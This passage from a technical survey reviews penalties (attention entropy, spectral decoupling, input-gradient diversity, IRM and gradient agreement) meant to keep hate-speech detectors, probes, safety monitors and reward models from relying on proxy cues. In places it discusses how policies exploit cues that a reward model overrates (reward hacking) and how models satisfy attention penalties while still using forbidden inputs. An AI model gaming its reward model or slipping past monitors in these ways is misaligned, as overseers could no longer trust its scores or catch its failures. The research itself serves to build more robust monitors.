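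The most relevant evidence on penalties comes from Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019). In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, they trained models with the penalty $-\lambda\log(1-m)$, where $m$ is the share of attention on a set of forbidden words. In one task, the pronouns in a biography determined its gender label. BERT's accuracy was 100% with the pronouns and 72.8% without them. When trained without the penalty, it placed 80.8% of its attention on the pronouns. The penalty cut that share to less than 0.001%, but accuracy was still 99.9%, so BERT must still have been using the pronouns.

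Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways for a model to do this. It can copy information about a forbidden word into the representations of neighbouring words before the attention step, or it can make the forbidden word's representation larger. For example, with even attention over 20 tokens, each has a weight of 0.05, so a token with a value of 100 contributes 5 to the average. That is as much as a token with a value of 5 contributes when it has all of the attention.

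On one task, which mixed film reviews with irrelevant sentences, two smaller models lost accuracy under the penalty, while BERT's accuracy stayed above 90%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lacked the capacity to work around the penalty. If so, larger models may more easily satisfy an attention penalty without changing what they rely on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in new weights for one example at a time shows little about the model. They also argued that attention can be one valid explanation among several. In one experiment, they gave a simple model that looked at each word separately the attention weights from an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order. On IMDb film reviews, the simple model's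 F1 was 0.905 with the LSTM's weights and 0.863 with equal weights, so the LSTM's weights contained information about which words mattered. F1 was 0.700 with weights from a model trained to imitate the LSTM's predictions using different attention.

However, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained LSTMs with attention fixed to be exactly even, the state EAR rewards most. F1 fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on the IMDb reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. A model with perfectly even attention can evidently still identify the relevant words.

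The two sides disagree about whether attention explains a model's predictions, but their results on penalties are compatible. Attention often reflects which inputs matter to a model trained without an attention penalty. Once training rewards a particular attention pattern, the model can produce it without relying on the inputs it attends to. Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks where the forbidden words were needed for high accuracy, so training strongly favored continuing to use them. A detector with other good cues available might switch to those instead. An editing test like the one in *UNMASK* could show whether it had switched, which a rise in attention entropy could not.

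### Spectral decoupling

Spectral decoupling avoids this problem by penalizing the output itself. *Gradient Starvation* proposes adding the squared score $s$ to the cross-entropy loss for each example:

$$-\log\sigma(ys) + \frac{\lambda}{2}s^2$$

Intuitively, a model can reduce its loss on a difficult example either by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also raises the scores of all the examples the model already gets right, and the penalty discourages those higher scores.

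Suppose a model scores two kinds of harmful message using a strong cue and a weak cue. The strong and weak cues have values of 2 and 0 in the first kind, and 0.4 and 0.5 in the second. After long training, cross-entropy approaches the smallest weights that give every message a margin of at least 1. With those weights, the weak cue supplies 61% of the second kind's score. If the strong cue doubles in both kinds, gradient starvation reduces the weak cue's share to 28%.

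With spectral decoupling, the loss for every message is lowest at the same margin. For $\lambda = 0.01$, that margin is about 3.36, which corresponds to a probability of 0.97. Two weights are enough to give both messages that margin. The weak cue then supplies 80% of the second message's score, both before and after the strong cue doubles. This is close to the equal-margin idea of Puli and colleagues.

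The example works because the first kind of message lacks the weak cue, whereas every message in the earlier two-feature case contained both cues in the same proportions.

*Gradient Starvation* tested spectral decoupling on small synthetic datasets and images. On the two interlocking groups of points, where ordinary training had used only the horizontal coordinate, spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it raised accuracy on deliberately perturbed images from 30.1% to 67.7% without lowering accuracy on normal ones.

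Another test was to classify coloured digits as low or high. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test images, spectral decoupling 68.4%, and a model trained on grey images 73.0%. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, the ordinary model and the model trained with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%. The model trained with spectral decoupling therefore still used colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, which let shape outweigh colour when both were present.

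This is a case of structural conflict. Colour was the better predictor in training, and the penalty lowered training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%, so the researchers would have rejected it under ordinary validation. They instead tuned the penalty on the test environment, which they acknowledge is not normally possible.

They also trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training set. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. They used a variant that pulls scores towards a target value instead of zero, and chose four settings to maximise worst-group accuracy, which required knowing which groups to check. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) tuned the same variant on test data in one of its experiments.

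### Recent work on detectors and reward models

EAR is still used, for instance as an option in *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for reducing bias in language models. But newer attention penalties tend to specify where attention should go instead of spreading it evenly. For example, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) aligns attention with the reasons people give for a label.

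*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) applies an attention penalty to reward models. Most reward models process text from left to right and score the two answers in a pair separately. Zang hid increasing amounts of text from the start of each prompt and answer, and found that accuracy dropped sharply only after about 80% of the text was hidden. The reward model's scores apparently depended mainly on how the answers ended.

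Zang's remedy uses a smaller BERT-family model as a teacher. The teacher reads both answers together, so its attention can connect any word in one with any word in the other. The penalty is the distance between the teacher's attention and a simulated version computed from the reward model's parameters. The reward model does not use this simulated attention to produce its score, so the link between the penalty and the model's reliance on any cue is even weaker than in EAR.

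The results are still encouraging. Zang trained policies against different reward models and had GPT-4o compare their answers, 100 at a time over five rounds. Against a policy trained with a standard reward model, the new policy won 37, tied 39 and lost 24 on helpfulness, and won 49, tied 21 and lost 30 on summaries. The strongest competitor was InfoRM, a method from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) that is meant to filter out features irrelevant to people's preferences. On summaries, the new policy won 39 and lost 35 against it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. These comparisons measure overall quality, so they don't show whether the penalty reduced reliance on length, tone or any other cue.

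*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) takes the opposite approach to spreading reliance across many features. It attributes reward hacking to reward models that use dense features people cannot interpret, and pushes the model to use a sparse set. This makes more sense than spreading reliance if most of the extra features are proxies.

### Which shifts these penalties address

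The evidence that these penalties help is strongest when a proxy stops matching the label after training but some training examples already contradict it. The coloured digits and the celebrity photographs both included such examples, and spectral decoupling made better use of them. If the proxy and the label are completely correlated in training, there are no such examples to use.

The list-based penalty has the clearest result on new domains. It reduced false alarms when detectors trained on Gab were applied to newspaper articles, though for a cue that people had already identified. There is also some evidence for EAR from text generation. *Weigh Your Own Words* (Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2023) used it to train GPT-2, an early language model, to write replies to hate speech. The paper reported that attention penalties improved the replies in most cases, especially for target groups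 missing from the training data. Writing replies is a different task from judging whether a message is hateful, and the Italian results show that EAR can fail even when the training and test data are in the same language.

Optimisation-induced shift is harder to handle. A policy can exploit any cue that the reward model still overrates, even if the penalty has made the model less confident in it. Best-of-$n$ selection depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change the selected answer. An output penalty helps only if it changes which answer scores highest. Zang's policies were under this optimisation pressure during training and outperformed those trained with a standard reward model, but a policy trained for longer might learn to exploit cues that the attention penalty left in place.

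## Penalties that push models' input gradients apart

Input-gradient penalties push several models, trained together, towards different cues, whereas attention and output penalties can leave a model relying on the same cue as before. The input gradient measures how much a model's output changes when each input or hidden feature changes slightly. If two hate speech detectors both react strongly to identity terms and little else, their gradients point in nearly the same direction.

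### Earlier uses in ensembles

Most ways of making an ensemble diverse push its members to make different errors on the training data. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, wanted members that all fit the training data but extrapolate differently. They call two models $f$ and $g$ locally independent at an input $x$ if the small change to $x$ that raises $g$ the most leaves $f$ unchanged. That change is a small step $\epsilon$ along the gradient of $g$, and its effect on $f$ is roughly

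$$f(x+\epsilon\nabla g(x)) - f(x) \approx \epsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x)$$

The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients, averaged over the training examples. It is zero when the gradients are at right angles on every example.

On five small tabular datasets, models trained from different random starting weights had an average squared cosine of 0.8 or more between their input gradients, and the penalty reduced this to about 0 in nearly every case. Ross and colleagues created a distribution shift by training on the half of the data closest to the centre and testing on the rest. The penalty raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.96 on a set of radar signals and from 0.92 to 0.96 on mushrooms, but AUC barely changed on the other three datasets. When they predicted deaths in intensive care from over a million patient visits, the penalty made no difference,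 but with only 1,000 training examples it raised AUC from 0.684 to 0.711. Their explanation is that more rules fit a small or selective dataset, so training with the penalty has more alternatives to find.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) used a similar penalty to defend against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. An image that fools one model often fools another trained on the same data. The penalty raised a five-model ensemble's accuracy from 14.1% to 45.3% on images crafted to fool a separately trained copy, but lowered it from 85.1% to 82.4% on unaltered photographs.

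The protection mostly disappeared when attackers could see the ensemble's own parameters. *TRS* (2021) reports that under one such attack, Kariyappa and Qureshi's method kept only 8.3% accuracy on small photographs, while a method that also made the gradients change slowly from one input to the next kept 50.5%. Slow change matters because two decision boundaries can zigzag tightly around the same line and be orthogonal to each other almost everywhere, even though the two models classify nearly every input the same way.

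### Many small classifiers on shared features

Teney and colleagues used input gradients for a different purpose, to produce the candidate models that someone later chooses between. Their method works as follows:

1. A shared feature extractor turns each input into a list of features, $h$. For photographs, they used a pretrained image network and kept its weights fixed.
2. Between 8 and 96 small classifiers, $g_1, g_2, \ldots$, predict the label from $h$. They have the same architecture but different starting weights.
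3. For each training example, the method computes the gradient of each classifier's top output with respect to $h$, then takes the dot product of the gradients for every pair of classifiers.
4. It adds these dot products, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the classification losses, and trains all the classifiers together.

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i + \lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k)$$

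Here $k$ runs over the training examples. The dot product can be negative, so opposite gradients reduce the loss even more than orthogonal ones. With two classifiers, this could produce a pair that contradict each other, which is why *TRS* uses the absolute value of the cosine. In a larger group, the gradients cannot all point in opposite directions. For $n$ gradients of equal length, the lowest possible average pairwise cosine is $-1/(n-1)$, or about $-0.03$ for 32 classifiers, which is close to orthogonal.

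To explain why different gradients should lead to different predictions, Teney and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion around a training example with features $h^{\text{tr}}$:

$$g_i(h) \approx g_i(h^{\text{tr}}) + (h-h^{\text{tr}})\cdot\nabla g_i(h^{\text{tr}})$$

All the classifiers fit the training label, so the first term is about the same for each. The penalty makes the second term differ between them, and the differences grow as $h$ moves away from the training example.

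Suppose two classifiers both give a harmful message a score of 2, and their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If a new harmful message differs from the old one by $(-3,0)$, the classifiers score it $-1$ and 2, so they disagree and one of them is right. If it differs by $(-3,-3)$, both score it $-1$ and miss it. The predictions diverge only when a shift affects the two features differently. These scores also rely on a linear approximation that gets worse with distance, so it is of little use for data far from the training set.

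Teney and colleagues add that, given simplicity bias, a set of models that differ from the ordinary one must include more complex ones.

### The four-part image experiment

The main test extended the digit-and-vehicle images of Shah and colleagues. Each image joined a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four parts agreed with the label, which is complete correlation. In each of the four test sets, only one part still matched the label and the others were random, so a model that ignored that part would score about 50%.

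The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best model on each test set. Teney and colleagues estimated the upper bounds by training on images in which only the relevant part predicted the label. Jacobian regularization penalizes the size of a single model's input gradient.

| Training method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
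| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| Jacobian regularization | 98.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 |
| Spectral decoupling | 99.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty, 32 models | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Input-gradient penalty, 96 models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

All 32 ordinary models used only the digit. Spectral decoupling did no better, although it had worked well on the coloured digits, where the proxy was wrong for some training images.

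With the input-gradient penalty, each of the other parts was used by some models, but the models specialised. The best model for house numbers scored 79% on the house-number test set and about 51% on digits and vehicles. The method therefore produces several models that each depend on one feature, and none of them would be a monitor that weighs all the evidence.

Training the models together was important. When Teney and colleagues first trained them one after another, each new model just used another pixel of the same digit.

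The result also depends on the setup. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) used the four-part images again in *Predicting is not Understanding*, where eight models trained with the same penalty averaged only 64.2% over the four test sets, compared with 73.7% in 2021. In the 2022 experiments, ordinary training averaged 62.5%, and using the penalty with 128 models raised the average to 79.2%. They also report that combining the models' predictions in an ensemble failed completely on these images.

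### Activity photographs and new visual styles

The gains were much smaller on realistic photographs. One dataset asks a model to recognise six activities, such as climbing, but the places change between training and test, for example from rock to ice. Teney and colleagues trained 64 classifiers with each method and obtained these accuracies, in percent:

| Training method | Average model | Ensemble of all models | Best model |
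|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Jacobian regularization | 63.7 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Spectral decoupling | 64.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |

The best model improved by 2.2 points, but the single-model penalties gave almost exactly the same improvement. Pushing the models apart gave a visible advantage only in the ensemble column, where it beat spectral decoupling by only about one point.

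Another dataset contains art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The researchers trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Averaged over the four styles, the best model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose most on cartoons (78.7% to 81.1%) and did not rise on photographs.

Achieving these figures for the best model requires knowing which model does best on the test set. The comparison model had the same advantage, since it was the best of 64, but the penalty makes the models vary more, which raises the maximum even if the typical model is no better. The typical model did improve slightly, from 82.0% to 82.9% across visual styles. For the activity photographs, however, the researchers also used the test set to tune the penalty's strength, so even the averages are somewhat optimistic.

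A test on a different set of images suggests that the selected models did not do well just by chance. Teney and colleagues took the models that did best on art paintings and used them to detect horses and people in the new images. The model trained with the input-gradient penalty had an AUC of 79.7, compared with 74.6 for the one trained without it and 76.3 for the best single-model penalty.

A developer would need more labels to choose between candidates whose accuracies are closer together. With 100 labelled examples, an accuracy of about 65% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so 100 examples are enough to distinguish a house-number model at 82% from one that is guessing, but not to choose reliably between models at 65% and 67%. In the 2022 follow-up, Teney and colleagues classified tissue images from new hospitals and found that labels for 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000,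 were enough to rank the models almost perfectly. But those labels came from the test hospitals themselves, and the models that did best on one group of new hospitals were usually not the best on another.

### Orthogonal gradients, identical reliance

Two models can have orthogonal gradients and still rely on the same proxy. Suppose a hate speech detector receives three features. The first two, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are copies of the same signal, the presence of an identity term, and $h_3$ reflects the meaning of the message. Model A computes $3h_1$ and model B computes $3h_2$. Their gradients are

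$$\nabla A = (3,0,0), \qquad \nabla B = (0,3,0), \qquad \nabla A\cdot\nabla B = 0$$

The penalty is zero, as if the models had nothing in common. But $h_1$ equals $h_2$ in every real message, so A and B always give the same score. Both wrongly flag "As a Muslim woman, I agree", and neither uses $h_3$. The Taylor argument fails here because no real message changes $h_1$ without also changing $h_2$.

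Ross and colleagues describe this problem in an appendix and propose fixing it by comparing the gradients only along directions in which real data vary. If only the identity signal varies, the data move along $(1,1,0)$. Both gradients project onto that direction as $(1.5,1.5,0)$, so their cosine is 1 and the penalty is at its maximum.

Something close to this happened with the four-part images. In the follow-up, models trained with the gradient penalty alone often depended on one or a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues added a second penalty that keeps each model's gradient close to the directions in which images naturally vary. With eight models, this raised the average accuracy from about 64% to 76%. They then removed both penalties and trained each model further on only the pixels it was most sensitive to, and the average reached 85%, close to the upper bound.

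*Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023) compares ensembles on blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs. An ensemble trained with Ross and colleagues' penalty scored 78.2%, and an ordinary ensemble scored 78.1%. An ensemble trained with the paper's own penalty, which pushes gradients apart most strongly in directions where the data vary most, scored 80.5%.

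This remedy needs data in which the features vary separately. If identity terms and hateful meaning always occurred together, all messages would vary along $(1,1,1)$. A model that used only $h_3$ would then have the same projected gradient as A, so the penalty would discourage a model that relies on the meaning as strongly as it would discourage another copy of the proxy. In the four-part experiment, the researchers learned the natural directions from unlabelled images that included the test sets, where the parts varied separately, so the method had already used unlabelled examples of the shift. Methods based on output disagreement use unlabelled data more directly.

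### Shrinking gradients and divided features

A dot product also falls when gradients get shorter. If a classifier turns a score $w\cdot h$ into a probability $p$, the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)w$. Suppose two identical classifiers give a message a probability of 0.6, and training then multiplies their weights by 17, which raises the probability to 0.999. The dot product of their gradients falls by a factor of about 200, despite the larger weights. Greater confidence has removed most of the penalty, but the classifiers still rely on exactly the same features.

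Trinh and colleagues avoid this by scaling every gradient to the same length. Teney and colleagues tried several kinds of normalization in 2021 but could not get any to work. They found that gradients of the score, which do not have this problem, worked about as well as gradients of the probability, so shrinking gradients probably do not explain most of their results. Shrinking could still matter for a monitor that becomes nearly certain on its training set.

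Choosing the number of models is also difficult. A hate speech detector may need to recognise both that a message is hostile and that its target is a group. With too many models, the penalty could split these cues, so that one model flags "I hate Mondays" for its hostility, another flags the Muslim woman's sentence for mentioning a group, and neither follows the intended rule. With too few, each model might mix good cues with proxies. Teney and colleagues acknowledge both risks in their 2021 paper and say they cannot guarantee that any of the models will be robust. More than 64 models seemed beneficial in that paper, but in their other paper, the version with natural directions worked well with 4 to 24 models and broke down with more.

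### How far the results carry over to monitors

Most later work has stayed with images. Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, applied the penalty to the attention heads of a single image transformer. On photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, accuracy went from 83.4% to 83.9%, a difference within the variation between runs. When they used labelled data from the new distribution to pick one head and ignore the rest, accuracy reached 88.0%, compared with 85.7% for the best head of an ordinary transformer. They leave language to future work.

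No one seems to have published a test of the full method on a text classifier fine-tuned from a language model. The gains may not carry over to text, because the largest came from models that worked directly on pixels, where the digit and the vehicle occupy separate coordinates. Words are discrete, so a text version would have to use hidden features, which are likely to mix many cues and hold several copies of each. The 2022 follow-up used 2,048 hidden features per image in an experiment on yes-or-no questions about images. On questions with unusual answers, the best of three models scored 66.5% without a penalty, 67.1% with the gradient penalty and 72.5% when the researchers also restricted the gradients to natural directions. This suggests that meaningful features are hard to find in a large hidden space with the gradient penalty alone.

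It also matters whether the feature extractor is fixed. The follow-up warns that if it isn't, training can copy the same feature into several channels, as in the identity-term counterexample. A developer who fine-tunes a whole language model as a monitor therefore could not just add this penalty to several output layers that share the model.

Probes are a better fit, because they are small classifiers on a language model whose weights stay fixed. A linear probe's input gradient is its weight vector, so the penalty makes the weight vectors orthogonal and takes almost no compute. The tissue experiment also used linear classifiers on fixed features. The best of 12 models scored 68.4% on the test hospitals without a penalty, 74.6% with the gradient penalty, and 81.6% with both the penalty and natural directions.

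The limited evidence from language models is less encouraging. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) trained mutually orthogonal probes on Llama 3 8B to detect harmful text, and increasing the number of probes from 16 to 128 brought no significant improvement. This shows that adding orthogonal probes is not enough by itself, but it doesn't test Teney and colleagues' approach, because the experiment used only 300 training samples and did not select the best probe. *Telling FIBS* (2026) detects sabotage using six linear probes on six layers of a language model, and fits each probe independently with no penalty to keep them apart.

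Reward models often have a suitable structure too. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles made of several linear heads on one shared network, but none of the methods it reviews penalizes aligned input gradients. If such heads were trained on a fixed network, orthogonal weights might stop them from all overrating the same cue. But optimising a policy favours answers that score well with the whole ensemble. This is more like the attacks in *TRS* than a new set of photographs, and the gradient penalty alone did badly against those attacks.

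## Penalties that make gradients agree across training environments

Input-gradient penalties push several models to use different cues, whereas gradient-agreement penalties push a single model, trained on data from several sources or "environments", to keep only the features that help in all of them. The gradient here is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, which determines how training changes them. If increasing the weight on a feature lowers the loss on posts from each of two forums, the feature probably helps on both. If it lowers the loss on one forum but raises it on the other, the feature may be a proxy.

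These penalties require knowing which environment each example came from, but developers usually lose that information by shuffling all their data together. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of photographs from two countries, where cows stand on grass 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the pooled data, grass is a good sign of a cow. The difference between 80% and 90% is visible only if the countries are kept separate, and it is a hint that grass is not part of what makes something a cow.

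### A detector trained on two forums

Suppose a hate speech detector has two features and a label $y$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The first feature reflects the meaning of a post and matches the label 80% of the time on both forum A and forum B. The second indicates whether the post contains an identity term, and it matches the label 90% of the time on forum A but only 40% on forum B, where members of the group the term refers to mostly talk about their own lives.

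If both weights start at zero, the gradient for each weight is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ times the average of $y$ multiplied by the feature:

| Feature | Forum A | Forum B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Identity term | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.15 |

Training moves each weight opposite to its gradient, so training on the pooled data increases both weights. If half the posts are hateful and the two features err independently, the weights settle at about 1.39 for meaning and 0.62 for the identity term. Only the separate columns show that training on forum B alone would lower the weight on the term.

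### The AND-mask, Fish and Fishr

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz et al., 2020) argues that averaging gradients acts like a logical "or", because a pattern can change the weights even if it helps in only one environment. The paper's version of the chess-book example adds a second book, which has handwritten solutions instead of red arrows. A learner with both books can solve every puzzle by using both shortcuts, but a learner with only the second book would not learn to follow arrows.

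Their AND-mask replaces the "or" with an "and". It computes a gradient $g_e$ for each of $d$ environments and updates parameter $j$ only if enough of them agree on the sign:

$$\Big|\sum_e \text{sign}(g_{e,j})\Big| \geq \tau d$$

With ten environments and $\tau = 0.6$, at least eight must agree. In the two-forum example with $\tau = 1$, the weight on the identity term stays at zero throughout training.

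Parascandolo and colleagues tested the AND-mask on synthetic data in which two interlocking spirals predicted the label in every environment. Each environment also had its own easy shortcut, and a simple linear rule could exploit all the shortcuts at once. The AND-mask was the only method that reached perfect accuracy once the shortcuts became random. In another test, they treated each photograph in CIFAR-10 as its own environment, and the mask stopped a network from memorising random labels. That version needs no environment labels, but it mainly removes patterns that hold in few examples, so it is unlikely to remove a pattern based on a common identity term. Parascandolo and colleagues say the mask is unlikely to be practical for all applications. *SAND-mask* (2021) is a later version that also takes into account whether the gradients agree in size.

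Fish, from Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, rewards agreement between whole gradients. Its objective subtracts the average dot product between the gradients of different environments from the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} - \gamma\,\frac{2}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i<j} 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,G_i\cdot G_j$$

Here $S$ is the number of environments, $G_i$ is the gradient in environment $i$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The factors $2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$ inside the sum cancel, which leaves a plain average over pairs. For the two forums, the identity term reduces the dot product from $0.09$ to $0.09 - 0.04 = 0.05$.

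Optimising this directly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of compute. Fish approximates it by copying the model, training the copy on one batch from each environment in turn, and then moving the original model part of the way towards the copy.

Shi and colleagues illustrate Fish with a linear model and two training environments, each with its own unreliable cue. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy in training and 57% in a new environment, while Fish reached 93% in both. Fish relied less on the unreliable cues, but it still gave each one half as much weight as the stable feature.

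*Fishr* (2021) compares how much gradients vary within each environment. As *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes it, the method computes the variance of the gradients of individual examples in each environment, $v_e$, and penalizes differences between these variances:

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_e \lVert v_e - \bar{v}\rVert^2$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average of the $v_e$. At the start of training in the two-forum example, the variance for meaning is 0.16 on both forums. For the identity term it is 0.09 on forum A and 0.24 on forum B, so the penalty detects the difference.

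### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) came before these methods and starts from a different idea. It looks for a representation of the data on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. That is hard to optimise, so Arjovsky and colleagues propose a practical version, IRMv1. The model outputs a score $\Phi(x)$, an imaginary multiplier $w$ rescales it, and the penalty is large if changing $w$ from 1 would reduce the loss $R^e$ in some environment:

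$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial R^e(w\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

For a detector that gives one feature a weight of $a$, where the feature matches the label in a share $q_e$ of posts, the derivative is

$$a\,\big(\sigma(a) - q_e\big)$$

This is zero when the detector's confidence, $\sigma(a)$, equals its accuracy. A detector that uses only meaning can satisfy this on both forums with $a = 1.39$, where its confidence is 0.8. A detector that uses only the identity term would need a confidence of 0.9 on one forum and 0.4 on the other, so its penalty is positive unless $a$ is zero.

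The difference between IRM and the AND-mask matters when a proxy works in both environments but better in one, as grass does for cows. Suppose the identity term matches the label 80% of the time on one forum and 90% on the other. At first, the gradients from both forums increase the term's weight. In a detector that uses only this term, the AND-mask allows the weight to grow until the confidence reaches 80%. IRM's penalty responds to the gap between the two forums, but only weakly, so $\lambda$ has to be large.

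### Coloured digits and the importance of tuning

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on the coloured digits later used to test spectral decoupling. They kept the training images in two environments, with colour matching the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test images, where the colours were reversed. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%.

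The model that the objective favours also depends heavily on $\lambda$. A model that uses only colour, with a confidence of 85%, has a total loss of about 0.85 over the two training environments, compared with 1.12 for the best model that uses only shape. The colour model's squared derivatives add up to just 0.015, so the objective favours the shape model over the colour model only if $\lambda$ is above about 19.

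A developer who picks $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out training data will therefore tend to pick a value that is too small. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, show the consequences. They built a benchmark called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. They gave every method the same search over settings and hid each environment in turn. On the coloured digits, average accuracy depended on how they chose the settings:

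| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| One training environment held out at a time | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers could use labelled data from the test environment. When settings were chosen using data from the training environments, average accuracy across all seven datasets was 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for IRM and 67.2% for the best specialised method. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three ways of choosing settings.

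This is strong evidence that careful tuning, larger networks and data augmentation explain much of what earlier papers attributed to specialised methods. It is weaker evidence against invariance itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the datasets other than the coloured digits, the environment changes how images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. A method that removes unstable proxies therefore has fewer to remove in those datasets.

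### Later results on text

Shi and colleagues report competitive results for Fish on DomainBed and on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. However, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* reviews studies that found IRM had no consistent advantage on WILDS, which includes text, and helped little when the environments were different genres of writing. IRM did better when researchers built environments that differed in the strength of a known bias.

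The paper's own experiments, from November 2026, fit this pattern. The researchers trained a linear classifier on top of DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed. They planted shortcuts in three text datasets, using three methods for each. They made the shortcuts stronger in one training environment than the other and reversed them in the test data. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data.

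In a more natural test, the model had to use short biographies to tell two professions apart. Gender matched the stereotype for 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the test data completely reversed this correlation. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, still slightly worse than guessing.

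Accuracy fell more when the removed cue carried real meaning. In one experiment, the name Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive film reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. With a strong penalty, the gap between the best and worst test conditions shrank from 29.6 to 5.5 points, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

A linear classifier on fixed features is essentially a probe, so these results are more encouraging for probes than for monitors made by fine-tuning a whole language model. A large model can memorise the examples where a proxy fails. Its gradients are then close to zero in every environment, so the penalty has little to compare. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* also warns that models with many parameters may satisfy the penalty without becoming more reliable.

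Another weakness of IRMv1 is that it checks only one number per environment, so errors can cancel when a score is too confident on some posts and not confident enough on others. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that IRMv1 can miss natural invariances even on very simple problems, and can do worse than ordinary training in new environments.

### How many environments are enough?

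Two environments were enough for the coloured digits, but that data had only one proxy. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse data with a set of stable features and $d_e$ unstable ones. They prove that, in the linear case, the best solution to the IRM objective uses only stable features if there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, the best solution generally relies on unstable features too.

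Several unstable cues can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose identity terms have an average strength of 2 as a sign of hate on forum A and 1 on forum B, while swear words have strengths of 1 and 2, with equal noise in all cases. Each cue varies between the forums, but their sum has a strength of 3 on both. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) does not penalize a model for relying on the sum, and using it lowers the loss. A third forum where both strengths are 1 would expose the problem, since the sum there is 2.

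Arjovsky and colleagues had already said that their guarantee needs many environments, but they found that two are often enough in practice. The two papers are easier to reconcile if one considers how many proxies the data contains. Experiments with a single planted proxy are the easy case, and a real preference dataset may well contain more unstable proxies than data sources to use as environments.

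In the non-linear case, even many environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only stable features close to the training data and relies on proxies everywhere else. So few training examples fall outside that region that the penalty is almost zero. On a sufficiently distant test distribution, the model behaves like one trained without the penalty on nearly every example, and its accuracy can be close to zero if the proxies' correlation with the label reverses there. The construction proves that the objective permits such a model, but not that training would find it. This still matters for reward models, because optimising a policy can move the policy's answers far from the data the reward model learned from.

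### Environments for monitors and reward models

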